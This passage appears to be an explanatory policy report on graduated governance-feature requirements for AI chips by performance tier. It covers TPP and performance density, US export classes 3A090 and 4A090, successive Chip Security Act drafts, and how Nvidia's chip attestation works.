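# Graduated governance-feature requirements across AI chip performance tiers

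## What a tiered mandate is, and how AI chips are ranked

A tiered mandate for AI chips is a rule under which the governance features a chip must have depend on its performance. AI chips are processors built for the arithmetic behind neural networks, and data centers connect thousands of them to train and run AI models. A governance feature is a function in a chip's hardware, firmware or software that lets someone other than the chip's user verify facts about the chip or limit what it does. For example, a mid-range chip might need only a way to prove its identity and the state of its firmware, while the fastest chips would also need a way to confirm their location or record how much they have computed. A tier is a performance range in which all chips must have the same set of features, and a tier boundary is the performance value that separates one tier from the next.

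Much of the interest in such features comes from a gap in export control. The United States restricts where companies may sell advanced AI chips, but officials decide on a licence before the chip ships. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the controls presuppose a way to check, after the sale, who is using a chip and whether it has gone on to a third country. The controls don't provide one. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, cite evidence that smugglers have diverted chips to controlled countries on a large scale, and survey functions inside the chip that could help.

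### Five governance features

*Device identity* consists of a secret key unique to one chip and a certificate from the maker, which together let the chip prove its identity over a network. A serial number on a label identifies the chip reliably only if the owner is honest, because anyone can copy a label.

*Attestation* is a signed statement from a chip about its identity, firmware and configuration, which a remote party can check. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a paper about identity for AI agents, distinguishes a credential, which proves an identity, from attestation, which proves that nobody has tampered with the system presenting the credential. The same distinction applies to chips. The IETF, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, divides the work among three roles. An attester supplies the evidence, a verifier checks it, and a relying party acts on the result.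 In a chip mandate, the chip would be the attester and an export authority might be the relying party. The drafter has to decide who the verifier is, which could be the chip's maker or another party.

*Location verification* means checking that a chip is where its owner says it is, for example by timing its replies to trusted servers. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply means the chip must be near the server. O'Gara and colleagues find this attractive partly because it gives honest buyers a cheap way to show that they still have their chips.

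*Usage metering* is a tamper-resistant record of how much computation a chip has done. Some laws already use amounts of computation to decide which rules apply. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and it attaches extra duties to such models. But Ansari notes that regulators have no independent technical way to check the totals developers report.

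An *interconnect restriction* limits how fast a chip can exchange data with other chips, or which chips it can exchange data with. Training a leading model requires fast links among a great many chips, so a chip that can exchange data with only a few neighbours is poorly suited to this, though it may still work well for smaller jobs. Unlike the other four features, which provide information about a chip, this one limits what its owner can do with it.

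### One cutoff or several tiers

A government that has settled on a list of features can write the mandate in three ways.

| Design | Mid-range chips must carry | The most powerful chips must carry |
|---|---|---|
| One high cutoff | Nothing | Every feature on the list |
| One low cutoff | Every feature on the list | Every feature on the list |
| Several tiers | A short list, such as identity and attestation | The short list plus location verification, usage metering or interconnect restrictions |

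There are good arguments for the high cutoff. Only a handful of developers work at the frontier of AI, and O'Gara and colleagues argue that governing them is both easier and more desirable than governing the many startups and academic researchers who also use AI hardware. A frontier developer typically trains on a very large number of advanced chips. They give the example of more than 100,000 Nvidia H100s, data-center processors commonly used as a yardstick for AI computing. They also cite an estimate that high-end data-center AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. A mandate confined to those chips would leave nearly all of the electronics industry unaffected.

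Its weakness is that chips just below the line carry no governance features. If thousands of them later turn up in the wrong place, or in one large cluster, officials can't check a key or request an attestation, and nobody can add a hardware key to a chip that has already left the factory. O'Gara and colleagues give some basis for this worry, mentioning customers who bought consumer graphics chips in bulk and connected them for AI training, in breach of Nvidia's terms of service.

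A low cutoff covers those chips, but it imposes the whole list of features on people who pose little risk. A university laboratory with a few mid-range cards would have to accept location checks and a usage record, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that careless designs could expose trade secrets or widen government surveillance. Some features may also not be ready. Ansari grades 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-step scale from deployable today to speculative, and puts on-chip metering on the third step, "requires R&D", meaning it is technically plausible but lacks a working prototype. If the full list includes metering, a low cutoff delays the sale of every mid-range chip until the least mature feature is ready. The drafter could shorten the list to avoid this, but then the most powerful chips would lack the features that matter most for them.

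A tiered mandate combines a low performance cutoff that triggers a few required features with a high cutoff that triggers many. Mid-range chips need only the features that disclose least about their owners, while the heavier requirements apply to the most powerful chips, where the stakes might justify them. The drawback is that the government has to defend at least two cutoffs, and chip designers have two that they can design chips to stay just below.

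### Measuring a chip

Any such scheme needs a number by which to sort chips, and US export rules already contain one. Total processing performance, or TPP, is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. The official definition appears in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a Commerce Department rule:

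TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate computations per second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), and the matrix arithmetic of neural networks consists mostly of repeating this step. The TPP formula multiplies MacTOPS by 2 because data sheets by convention count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. The figure on a data sheet may therefore already be 2 × MacTOPS, in which case doubling it again would be a mistake. If the two numbers being multiplied have different bit lengths, the formula uses the larger bit length. If a chip has several processing units, their TPPs are added together.

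Multiplying by bit length puts chips that work at different precisions on one scale. In the rule's example, a chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and one that performs 300 trillion at 16 bits both have a TPP of 4,800. If a chip supports several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest of the resulting values. The calculation uses the highest speed the maker has published, regardless of the speed the chip reaches in real work.

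For the H100, the figures in common use are about 989 trillion 16-bit floating-point operations per second and a die (the piece of silicon that holds the circuits) of about 814 square millimetres. The first figure already includes the factor of 2, so:

TPP ≈ 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

Two outside conversions agree with this. A January 2025 rule, since rescinded, would have capped many countries at 790 million TPP. Khaleej Times' *How the new AI chip rule from the US will work* quotes an export-control analyst, Divyansh Kaushik, who equated the cap to nearly 50,000 H100s, or about 15,800 TPP each. A November 2026 rule sets a threshold of 12 million "aggregate TPP", the combined TPP of all chips in a data center or linked data centers. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays an estimate that this equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, or about 16,000 TPP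 each.

The official definition uses a chip's dense speed. Some chips can skip part of the work when a matrix has zeros in a suitable pattern, and makers like to advertise the resulting "sparse" speed, which for the H100 is about twice the dense one. Using the sparse speed would give the H100 a TPP of about 31,700, and this kind of error can move a chip across a legal threshold. For instance, Compute Law Blog's *Export control compliance for running advanced AI chips* (2026) lists the H100 among chips too powerful for a licensing policy that requires a TPP under 21,000, although the chip's dense figure is well under that limit.

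The second official measure is performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

The applicable area includes all logic dies made on a process with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind found in advanced chips, but not memory chips in the same package. For the H100, the calculation is 15,800 ÷ 814, or a little over 19.

The Commerce Department introduced this measure in October 2023. It replaced interconnect speed, which had been part of the earlier test, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. Compute Law Blog explains that the department made the change because buyers could wire together many small chips to match one restricted chip. Suppose a designer cuts the H100 into four equal chips. Each would have a quarter of the H100's TPP, about 3,950, on about 204 square millimetres. The density would still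 be a little over 19, so a rule based on density would still cover the smaller chips.

With two measures, however, AI chips can no longer be ranked in a single order from weak to strong. A large, less advanced chip with a TPP of 4,500 spread over 800 square millimetres is faster than one of those quarter-size chips, but its density is below 6. Under the January 2025 text, the slower, denser chip falls into the stricter export class. A drafter who adopts both measures has to accept results like this one, or grade by TPP alone and give up the protection against small, dense chips.

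### The export classes 3A090 and 4A090

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, keeps a coded list of goods for which some exports need a licence. Code 3A090 covers advanced AI chips. Its paragraph a covers the most powerful, including any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and paragraph b covers a band below them. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set out both paragraphs in their present form. Chips with a TPP below 4,800 are exempt from a and b if their makers neither design nor market them for data centers, which exempts many gaming cards. Paragraph c covers high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Code 4A090 covers computers, assemblies and components that contain 3A090 chips, so that an exporter cannot avoid the control by shipping the chip inside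 a server.

Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the chip's class, the destination and the customer. Before November 2026, the licence requirement covered shipments to about 40 countries, and shipments anywhere in the world to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing a higher risk of diversion, with an exception for US-headquartered companies. It also requires a licence, anywhere in the world, for chips that the exporter knows will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in any of those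 embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists main changes concerning destinations, data centers and chip manufacturers, but none to the TPP formula.

The United States already sorts AI chips by performance and treats the bands differently, and a tiered mandate could use the same bands. Today the bands control permission to export. A bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026 would also control exports, using two performance thresholds. According to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026), exporters would need a licence above the first threshold, and any sale to a country of concern would be unlawful above the second. The bill would not require any features inside the chip.

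### The position in December 2026

No mandate that grades governance features by chip performance appears to be in force anywhere as of early December 2026, but Congress is close to requiring some kind of governance feature. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips that go abroad. By November it was in the Senate's version of the annual defence authorization bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Unnamed people told the reporter Maggie Eastland that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, agreed on 3 December to include it in the final package. Both chambers still have to pass the package, though Congress has passed one every year for half a century. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy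 group The Alliance for Secure AI, was more cautious in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), giving as much as a 65% chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures pass.

Nvidia has also moved toward chip tracking. It belongs to an industry group that had earlier called the idea untested and possibly infeasible, but on 30 November Nvidia said it would require specialist cloud firms outside the United States to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track where processors are for US government audits. As Eastland describes the bill, its only requirement would be a tracking mechanism, which would apply to one class of chips and only to those that are exported. Chips that stayed in the United States would be exempt, however powerful they were.

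## Choosing what to grade by: chip performance, destination or buyer

Under a performance-tiered mandate, duties rise with a chip's speed. The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act uses performance to decide which chips the law covers, but the only grounds it names for varying the duties on those chips are where a chip goes and who is involved in the deal. A drafter has to choose among these three grounds before setting tier boundaries, because each tracks a different risk.

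### What each ground tracks

A chip's performance indicates how much it could add to a dangerous project if the wrong people had it, but not how likely they are to get it. An H100 has the same total processing performance (TPP) whether it is in an Ohio university or a smuggler's warehouse.

Destination tracks the risk that a chip ends up in a country the government wants to keep it out of, either directly or because smugglers use the first country as a stopover. Grading by buyer targets the risk that whoever holds the chip will misuse it, rent it to someone who will, or sell it on.

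| Ground | Risk it tracks | Who can check it | Can it change after sale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | How much the chip could add to a dangerous project | Anyone with the maker's published figures and the die area | No |
| Destination | Diversion to a country of concern, or through a stopover | The exporter at shipment; later, only someone who can audit the site or check the chip's location | Yes, when the chip moves or the government reclassifies the country |
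| Buyer | Misuse, rental or resale by the holder | Exporters and licensing officials, from company records and investigations | Yes, through resale, a takeover or new facts about the buyer |

Recent licensing decisions show how hard it is to grade buyers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, though none had shipped. Both firms are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, so one department approved buyers that another regards as a security risk. Megaspeed, a Singapore data-center company and a major Nvidia customer, faced allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China. Commerce agents investigated it for months, but the department did not add it until 23 November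 2026 to the Entity List, which lists foreign organisations that need a special licence to receive US goods. A mandate that relied on that list would have treated Megaspeed as an ordinary customer until then.

A country's category can also change after chips are installed there, as Malaysia's did in November when the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its licence requirement. A Chinese developer can also rent chips in a Malaysian data center and use them over the internet, and a location check will correctly show that the chips are in Malaysia. Catching such rentals requires a rule about customers, such as the November rule on data centers above 12 million aggregate TPP.

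The stability of performance matters most for hardware features, because a maker decides what goes into a chip long before it knows who will buy it. Suppose a rule required a hardware identity key only in chips bound for Southeast Asia. The maker could put the key in every chip or produce two versions. If it produced two, a German firm might buy a chip without a key and resell it to Malaysia two years later, when nobody could add one. Destination and buyer therefore work as grading criteria only for measures that someone can add or switch on later, such as software, firmware updates and audits. Performance also works for features in the silicon, because the maker knows the chip's TPP at the design stage.

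### What the Chip Security Act would require

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, as co-lead. Senator Tom Cotton leads the Senate companion bill, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the act. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the House bill 42–0 in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*.

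Huizenga (2026) offered *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* for the annual defence bill on 28 June 2026. It would give the Secretary of Commerce one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that leave the United States or change hands abroad. The mechanism must allow "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted" to a destination of concern, meaning a country under a US arms embargo or any other country the Secretary names.

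The amendment covers products in export classes 3A090 and 4A090. It also covers 5A002.z, which is for encryption-controlled products with the performance of advanced AI chips, along with related codes and equivalent products. It excludes ordinary central processors, network switch chips, and anything its maker neither designs nor markets for data centers. The wording may need a fix, because class 3A090 includes high-bandwidth memory in its paragraph c, and memory can't respond to a location check by itself. A drafter who wants to cover only processors could name paragraphs a and b.

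**Mechanisms.** The amendment lists several acceptable kinds:

- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's approved site;
- periodic attestations that all the chips are accounted for, from a company with US headquarters, its subsidiary, or another entity the Secretary considers reliable;
- "ping-based" location checks, in which a trusted server times a chip's replies;
- other mechanisms, or combinations of them, that can show with significant confidence that a chip has not gone astray.

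"Attestation" here means a company's statement about its stock of chips, not a chip's signed statement about its own firmware. A US company that attests must also show that it keeps continuous, secure control of the chips through operation, repair and disposal. That condition mentions only US-headquartered companies and their subsidiaries, so it is unclear whether a foreign entity on the Secretary's reliable list would have to meet it.

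Of the listed mechanisms, only the ping relies on the chip itself. The Secretary could implement the law entirely through audits and company statements, without requiring a governance feature on any chip.

The amendment lets the Secretary require mechanisms that vary "by geographical region and by party", in light of national security, foreign policy and the risk of diversion. It doesn't define "geographical region" or "party", so a party might be the exporter, the buyer, the data-center operator or the final user.

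Performance is not on the list. This clause would therefore give the Secretary a weak basis for requiring more of the fastest chips, since courts often read a list of permitted grounds as excluding others. The mention of diversion risk helps a little, because faster chips are presumably more attractive to smugglers. But diversion risk is a reason for varying the duties by region and party, and it doesn't clearly add performance as another ground. On the plain reading, an H100 with a TPP of about 15,800 and a data-center chip with a TPP of 4,800 would face the same duties if they went to the same buyer in the same country.

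Under the amendment, the section must not be read as directing the Secretary to require a mechanism that could hinder what a chip can do. The amendment's examples are a kill switch, which disables a chip remotely, and geofencing, which stops it working outside a set area. The same clause would probably cover an interconnect restriction, but probably not usage metering, unless the metering slowed the chip. The section also must not be read as directing a location check that needs physical changes to hardware, or as applying to chips in the United States.

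These limits are weaker than a ban. They establish that Congress is not ordering kill switches, and another clause preserves the Secretary's enforcement powers under other laws. The hardware limit applies only to location verification, so it would not block a rule requiring a hardware identity key for another purpose.

**Later enhancements.** Within two years of enactment, and annually for three more years, the Secretary would have to assess whether better mechanisms are available. Each assessment would have to cover ways to prevent tampering and any other method the Secretary considers appropriate against unauthorised use. It would have to estimate each method's cost and how much a determined party would have to spend to defeat it at scale, and determine whether the method would slow the chip or create new vulnerabilities. A drafter of a tiered mandate would want this information for each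 feature, and no agency has to produce it today.

The Secretary may require enhanced mechanisms within two years of completing an assessment. If the act became law at the end of 2026, the first enhancements could arrive as late as the end of 2030. The act includes the region-and-party clause in the initial requirements but does not repeat it for the enhancements, which the Secretary may require in "any covered integrated circuit product." "Any" might mean every covered chip or whichever chips the Secretary selects. If it allows selection, a future Secretary could impose more requirements on the most powerful chips.

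### How the text changed from 2025 to 2026

All the versions define coverage by export class, including an early text published by the House Select Committee on China. That text gave no examples of a chip security mechanism. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up substitute of 15 July 2025, added examples and extended the deadline for the first requirements from 180 days to a year.

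The July draft also appears to remove two subjects from the later assessment. One is "workload verification methods", which check what computations a chip has run and are close to usage metering. The other is ways to modify how a chip works after someone has acquired it illicitly. Neither subject is in the 29 August draft, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Huizenga, 2025). The Secretary could still study them under the open-ended wording about "any other method", but would no longer have to.

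| | August 2025 draft | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| What the mechanism must do | Permit location verification | Verify whether the chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern |
| Grounds for varying it | None named | Region and party |
| Enhancements that the Secretary identifies | The Secretary must require them | The Secretary may require them |
| Who must supply data for the government's record | Holders of export licences | Anyone involved in the design, manufacture, sale, security or transfer of exported chips |
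| Notice to Congress before a waiver | 7 days | 30 days |

The difference in the first row of the table affects how precise a location check must be. Under the August wording, an owner would need some way to establish where a chip is, whereas a much coarser check can meet the June wording, which only requires establishing that the chip is not somewhere forbidden.

The reporting requirement became stricter between the August draft and the June text. The August draft required a licence holder to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or showed signs of tampering. Under the June text, the final rule may require a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after a reasonable time for repairs. A chip that stopped responding would then be reportable even if its owner knew of no wrongdoing.

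Between the two drafts, the sponsors moved from one duty for every covered chip to duties that can differ by place and party. This is a kind of tiering, and it suits the mechanisms they chose, because audits, company statements and firmware checks can all begin after a chip has left the factory.

### Where the bill stands

The June amendment was a proposal to the House. In July a package of changes to the Senate's defence bill also included the act, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks, in *Tech* (2026). Senate Democrats then blocked debate on the whole defence bill over its cost and the war with Iran. The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. In November, Lau and colleagues write, lawmakers were circulating revised versions of the chip provisions. The Trump administration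 had not endorsed them, though officials had begun working with Congress on two companion bills, according to The Korea Times.

After Senator Tim Scott agreed on 3 December to include the act, negotiators expected to release the final defence package within days. People familiar with the talks told Eastland that the chip bills had undergone "minimal changes". The main structure therefore probably survives, but the wording of any clause may have changed, and because several versions are in circulation, it is unclear which one the negotiators started from.

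Eastland describes the requirement as a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism. Both the August draft and the June text list location checks and inventories among the acceptable mechanisms, so it isn't clear from her description which version the negotiators started from. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who backs the act, summarized it more broadly before the hearing that day, calling for a tag on any chip that leaves the United States. The June text would cover fewer chips, since it exempts those outside the data-center market.

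Anyone drafting a tiered mandate should first check the region-and-party clause in the enacted text. If the negotiators added performance to that clause, Congress will have authorised performance tiers. If they kept the June wording, performance tiers would need either a generous reading of the enhancement clause or a new law.

### The case against the mandate, and the sponsors' replies

The technology industry has opposed the act, and Nvidia's industry group questioned whether chip tracking is feasible. Nvidia's own tracking requirement for overseas cloud firms weakens that objection. The objection may still hold for smugglers, because software that works for a cooperative customer might not work against someone trying to fool it.

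Location checks raise security concerns as well. They need software that responds to a remote server, and an attacker may find a flaw in it. The June amendment would also let the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and current end user of every covered chip abroad. That record would be valuable to foreign intelligence services because it would show where a rival's computing capacity is and who uses it.

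The remaining objection is that foreign customers who dislike being tracked could buy chips from another country's makers, and the United States would then lose both the sale and the tracking information. This is a stronger argument against grading by destination than against grading by performance. If an Indonesian buyer has to accept checks that a German buyer avoids, the Indonesian buyer has an extra reason to buy elsewhere.

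The sponsors argue that exports need some such safeguard if they are to continue. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), committee chairman Brian Mast points to repeated espionage, theft and diversion, and argues that a country exporting advanced chips needs confidence that they won't reach the Chinese military. Huizenga describes the bill as a way of "scaling up best security practices". The 2025 drafts also said that better detection of smuggling could allow looser export controls and larger shipments to more countries. The June version requires the Secretary's first report to include any recommendations for more flexible treatment of countries that receive chips with the mechanisms.

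Many of the June provisions seem intended to address critics' objections. The techniques must be feasible when the law takes effect. The Secretary must prioritize confidentiality and cybersecurity in any later enhancement, and must propose how the rules would work in countries with strict data laws. A waiver is available if the mandate harms US competitiveness, but only if the Secretary also finds the mechanisms inconsistent with national security and concludes that other export-control powers have fallen short.

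The cost to the government looks small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates it at $12 million from 2026 to 2031, assuming Congress appropriates the money. That estimate is for the version of the bill the committee approved in March, and it covers federal spending, not what chipmakers and their customers would pay.

The replies are reasonable, but the concessions make the mandate easier to evade. An auditor who counts the chips can't confirm that they are still there a month later. A company's attestation is reliable only if the company is honest, and Megaspeed's history suggests that officials may need months or years to learn which companies to distrust. The checks that would catch a dishonest owner need support in the chip, but the June text does not direct the Secretary to require any new hardware for verifying location.

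### When performance is the better ground

Grading by only one of chip performance, destination or buyer can miss relevant differences between sales. If a large US cloud company and a newly founded reseller each send 2,000 H100s to Malaysia, only a rule based on the buyer can treat the sales differently. It probably should, because the cloud company will run the chips itself and has much to lose if they disappear. If the reseller orders 2,000 H100s one month and 2,000 chips with a TPP of 5,000 the next, all for the same country, a rule based only on the buyer or the destination would treat the orders the same, even though the H100s provide about three times as much computing power.

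Performance is the better basis for grading when a feature has to be built into the silicon, because the maker doesn't know who will eventually own the chip. It is also better when the danger doesn't depend on where the chip goes. A government worried about reckless AI development by anyone, including its own companies, gains little from a rule that exempts domestic chips. A performance threshold is also harder to evade by setting up a new company or shipping through a third country, although designers can still respond by making slower chips.

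Grading by destination or buyer works better than grading by chip performance when the concern is smuggling and the measures can start after manufacture, because it lets a government leave most owners alone. If nearly all diversion passes through a few countries and a few kinds of reseller, daily location checks on every H100 in Germany would burden many honest owners and catch very few smugglers. But grading by destination or buyer depends on officials knowing who the risky buyers are.

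The grounds can be combined, and US export control already does this when it decides which shipments of 3A090 chips need a licence. A separate amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June also pairs a definition of covered chips with a definition of countries of concern. For governance features, the natural combination is to let performance decide what a chip must be able to do, and let destination and buyer decide which functions are switched on and how often someone checks. A simple version might look like this:

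| | Established buyer in a low-risk country | Unproven buyer or high-risk country |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-range chip | Identity and attestation built in; one check at each resale | The same features; regular remote checks and a yearly audit |
| Most powerful chips | Location verification and metering also built in; location checks a few times a year, metering off | The same features; daily location checks, metering on |

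The built-in features are the same across each row because a chip in the left-hand column may move to the right-hand column when its owner sells it, when it is too late to add hardware. Grading by destination and buyer therefore saves trusted owners from intrusive checks but does not make their chips cheaper to design or build. It also requires more rules. With two performance tiers, three groups of countries and two classes of buyer, an exporter would have to track twelve combinations, and a chip could pass through several of them during its life.

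Adding "by chip performance" to the June amendment's clause on region and party would let the Secretary require more of the fastest chips. The Secretary would still need a separate power to require new hardware for location checks, so the top tier would at first have to rely on firmware and any security hardware the chips already contain.

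## Assigning features to tiers, starting with identity and attestation

A drafter who bases requirements on chip performance has to assign each governance feature to a tier. Most of the features are worth little unless the chip can also prove its identity and the state of its firmware, so it makes no sense to require them in a tier that doesn't also require those proofs.

### Why identity and attestation come first

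Suppose a government wants to know whether 500 chips are still in Singapore. A server there sends each chip a message and times the reply. If the replies don't show which chip sent them, the owner can ship the chips abroad and leave an ordinary computer in Singapore to answer. A secret key inside each chip prevents this, unless the owner can copy the key to that computer. If altered firmware could read out the key, the government has to check the firmware as well.

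Usage metering depends even more on firmware. A genuine key can show that a count of operations came from a particular chip, but altered firmware could have halved the count before the chip signed it. Attestation lets an official check that the chip is running the firmware version that counts correctly.

Whether an interconnect restriction needs identity or attestation depends on its design. A chip that may exchange data at full speed only with approved partners has to recognise them, which requires identity. A speed limit fixed in the silicon needs neither identity nor attestation, because software cannot change it. An official could confirm the limit by testing a few sample chips in a laboratory.

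Location and usage reporting depend on identity and attestation, but a chip can prove its identity and firmware without reporting its location or usage. Identity and attestation are therefore the natural minimum for a mid-range chip, and a drafter can add the other features in higher tiers.

### How attestation works

Nvidia's data-center chips are a well-documented example. The process starts in the factory and ends with the verifier's decision:

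1. During manufacture, the maker burns a secret signing key into the chip. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, software, firmware and the host computer never have access to this key in the company's Blackwell chips.
2. The maker issues a certificate, which states that a particular public key belongs to a genuine chip. Anyone can use the public key to check the chip's signatures, but nobody can use it to forge them.
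3. Each time the chip starts, it checks that the maker signed its firmware and refuses to run anything else. Engineers call this secure boot. In measured boot, the chip also computes a hash of the firmware, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. These hashes are the chip's measurements.
4. The verifier sends the chip a fresh random number.
5. The chip puts the random number and its measurements into a report and signs it.
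6. The verifier checks the chip's certificate, confirms that the maker hasn't revoked it, and checks the signature on the report.
7. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values for approved firmware and returns a pass or a fail.

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains the start-up checks. A developer's post on Nvidia's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, lists the steps in the exchange between chip and verifier.

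The random number prevents an owner from recording a good report and sending it again after altering the firmware or selling the chip. The comparison with reference values detects when an owner has installed an old firmware release that has a known security flaw. The maker's signature on that release is genuine, but the release's hash no longer matches an approved version.

A device often has a chain of certificates, each used to verify the next. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* shows a chain of four for the ConnectX-9, a network card. The factory writes the fourth into protected memory, and the card generates further certificates every time it starts.

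Nvidia runs a verifier, the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service, but a government doesn't have to rely on it. Intel (2026) offers a service that verifies Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips, and Nvidia's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* list a verifier that runs on a local machine. An export authority could also run its own verifier, but it would still need reference values from Nvidia, which produces them along with each version of the chip's basic firmware. A mandate should therefore require makers to supply reference values and explain what each one covers, since the developer on Nvidia's forum had read the source code and still had to ask what the "driver" measurements covered.

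A key in silicon also lasts as long as the chip. Ansari relays a warning from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, that owners may have to replace hardware if its built-in cryptography becomes obsolete. A rule for chips that will be used for many years should specify a signature method that cryptographers expect to stay secure that long.

### Attestation without confidential computing

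Nvidia developed attestation as part of *confidential computing*, which encrypts a customer's data and code so that even the machine's operator can't read them. A drafter who wants only attestation might mistakenly require confidential computing, which would affect the cost.

Nvidia measured the slowdown from confidential computing on its HGX B300 server, using the large language model Qwen3.5. Throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on the number of simultaneous requests and the length of the text. The company attributes the loss to encryption, extra work to launch tasks, and slower transfers between the main processor and the GPU. Attestation typically happens once at startup and doesn't slow individual requests.

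Confidential computing also needs a main processor from Intel or AMD with suitable security features, as Nertney and Mandakolathur explain, so mandating it would constrain the rest of the server. If mid-range chips only have to prove their identity and firmware, the rule should require a signed report from the AI chip and leave confidential computing optional for customers.

### What a mid-range chip could prove

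A mid-range chip with only identity and attestation can prove that it is genuine, because it holds a key that the maker has certified. It can also prove that it runs approved firmware and that it matches an entry in a registry, which might record the chip's model, tier and registered owner. Ansari thinks such a registry is easier to enforce for advanced chips than for most goods because fewer than two dozen factories worldwide made those chips as of 2023, counting factories with processes below 14 nanometres.

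The chip can't prove where it is, because its attestation report would be the same in Frankfurt as in an embargoed country. The report also doesn't identify the renter. It doesn't show what the chip is computing either, since the measurements cover firmware and driver software but not the customer's program. A chip training a weapons model and one rendering a film could therefore produce identical measurements. Proving what program ran would need a more elaborate form of attestation, which Ansari classes as "requires R&D" for AI chips.

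A chip may also fail to reply because it is broken, in storage or in a smuggler's warehouse. Nertney and Mandakolathur note that Nvidia's design does not protect against denial-of-service attacks, such as an operator cutting the power. To prevent owners from avoiding every check by unplugging their chips, a mandate has to specify how often a chip must report, how long the owner has to repair one that stops reporting, and when a failure to report becomes a violation.

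### Which chips already support it

Nvidia documents attestation for several generations of data-center chips, from Hopper, which includes the H100, to Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin.

| Chips | Attestation | Other details |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper: H100, H200 | Yes, through Nvidia's software tools | Not available in Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service |
| Blackwell data-center chips: B200, B300 | Yes | Available in Fleet Intelligence |
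| Vera Rubin | Yes | Available in Fleet Intelligence |
| RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition | Yes | Confidential computing for one GPU at a time |
| GB10, in the DGX Spark desktop computer | Unclear | No confidential computing |

Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence, its tracking service for overseas cloud firms, relies on a small open-source program installed on each server. The program collects measurements that the GPU signs and sends them for verification daily or on demand. This is close to the base tier of a mandate, though a private company runs the service.

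The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* reports that the service covers more than 100,000 GPUs. The number that undergo attestation may be lower, because the service also monitors Hopper chips, for which it offers no attestation. This seems to be a choice about the service rather than a hardware limit, since Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* states that Hopper and Blackwell use the same process and software. Nvidia has not disclosed penalties for cloud firms that fail to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

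Support is patchier outside the main data-center lines. Nvidia's *Supported Platforms*, a hardware list for one form of confidential computing, includes the Server Edition of the RTX PRO 6000, a professional graphics card, but not the Workstation Edition or any GeForce gaming card. Those cards might still be able to do attestation alone, but a drafter shouldn't assume that they can.

A drafter also should not assume that other makers' chips work like Nvidia's. AMD's SEV-SNP technology protects programs and supports attestation, but Ansari notes that its attestation sits mainly on the central processor. It does not show that AMD's AI accelerators can identify themselves as an H100 can. The same question arises for TPUs, the AI chips Google designs. Before setting a start date, the government should ask each maker to demonstrate, on a production chip, a unique key, a report that an outsider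 can verify, and a set of reference values. Otherwise a rule modelled on Nvidia's documents might give Nvidia a head start over its competitors.

### Shared silicon and separate designs

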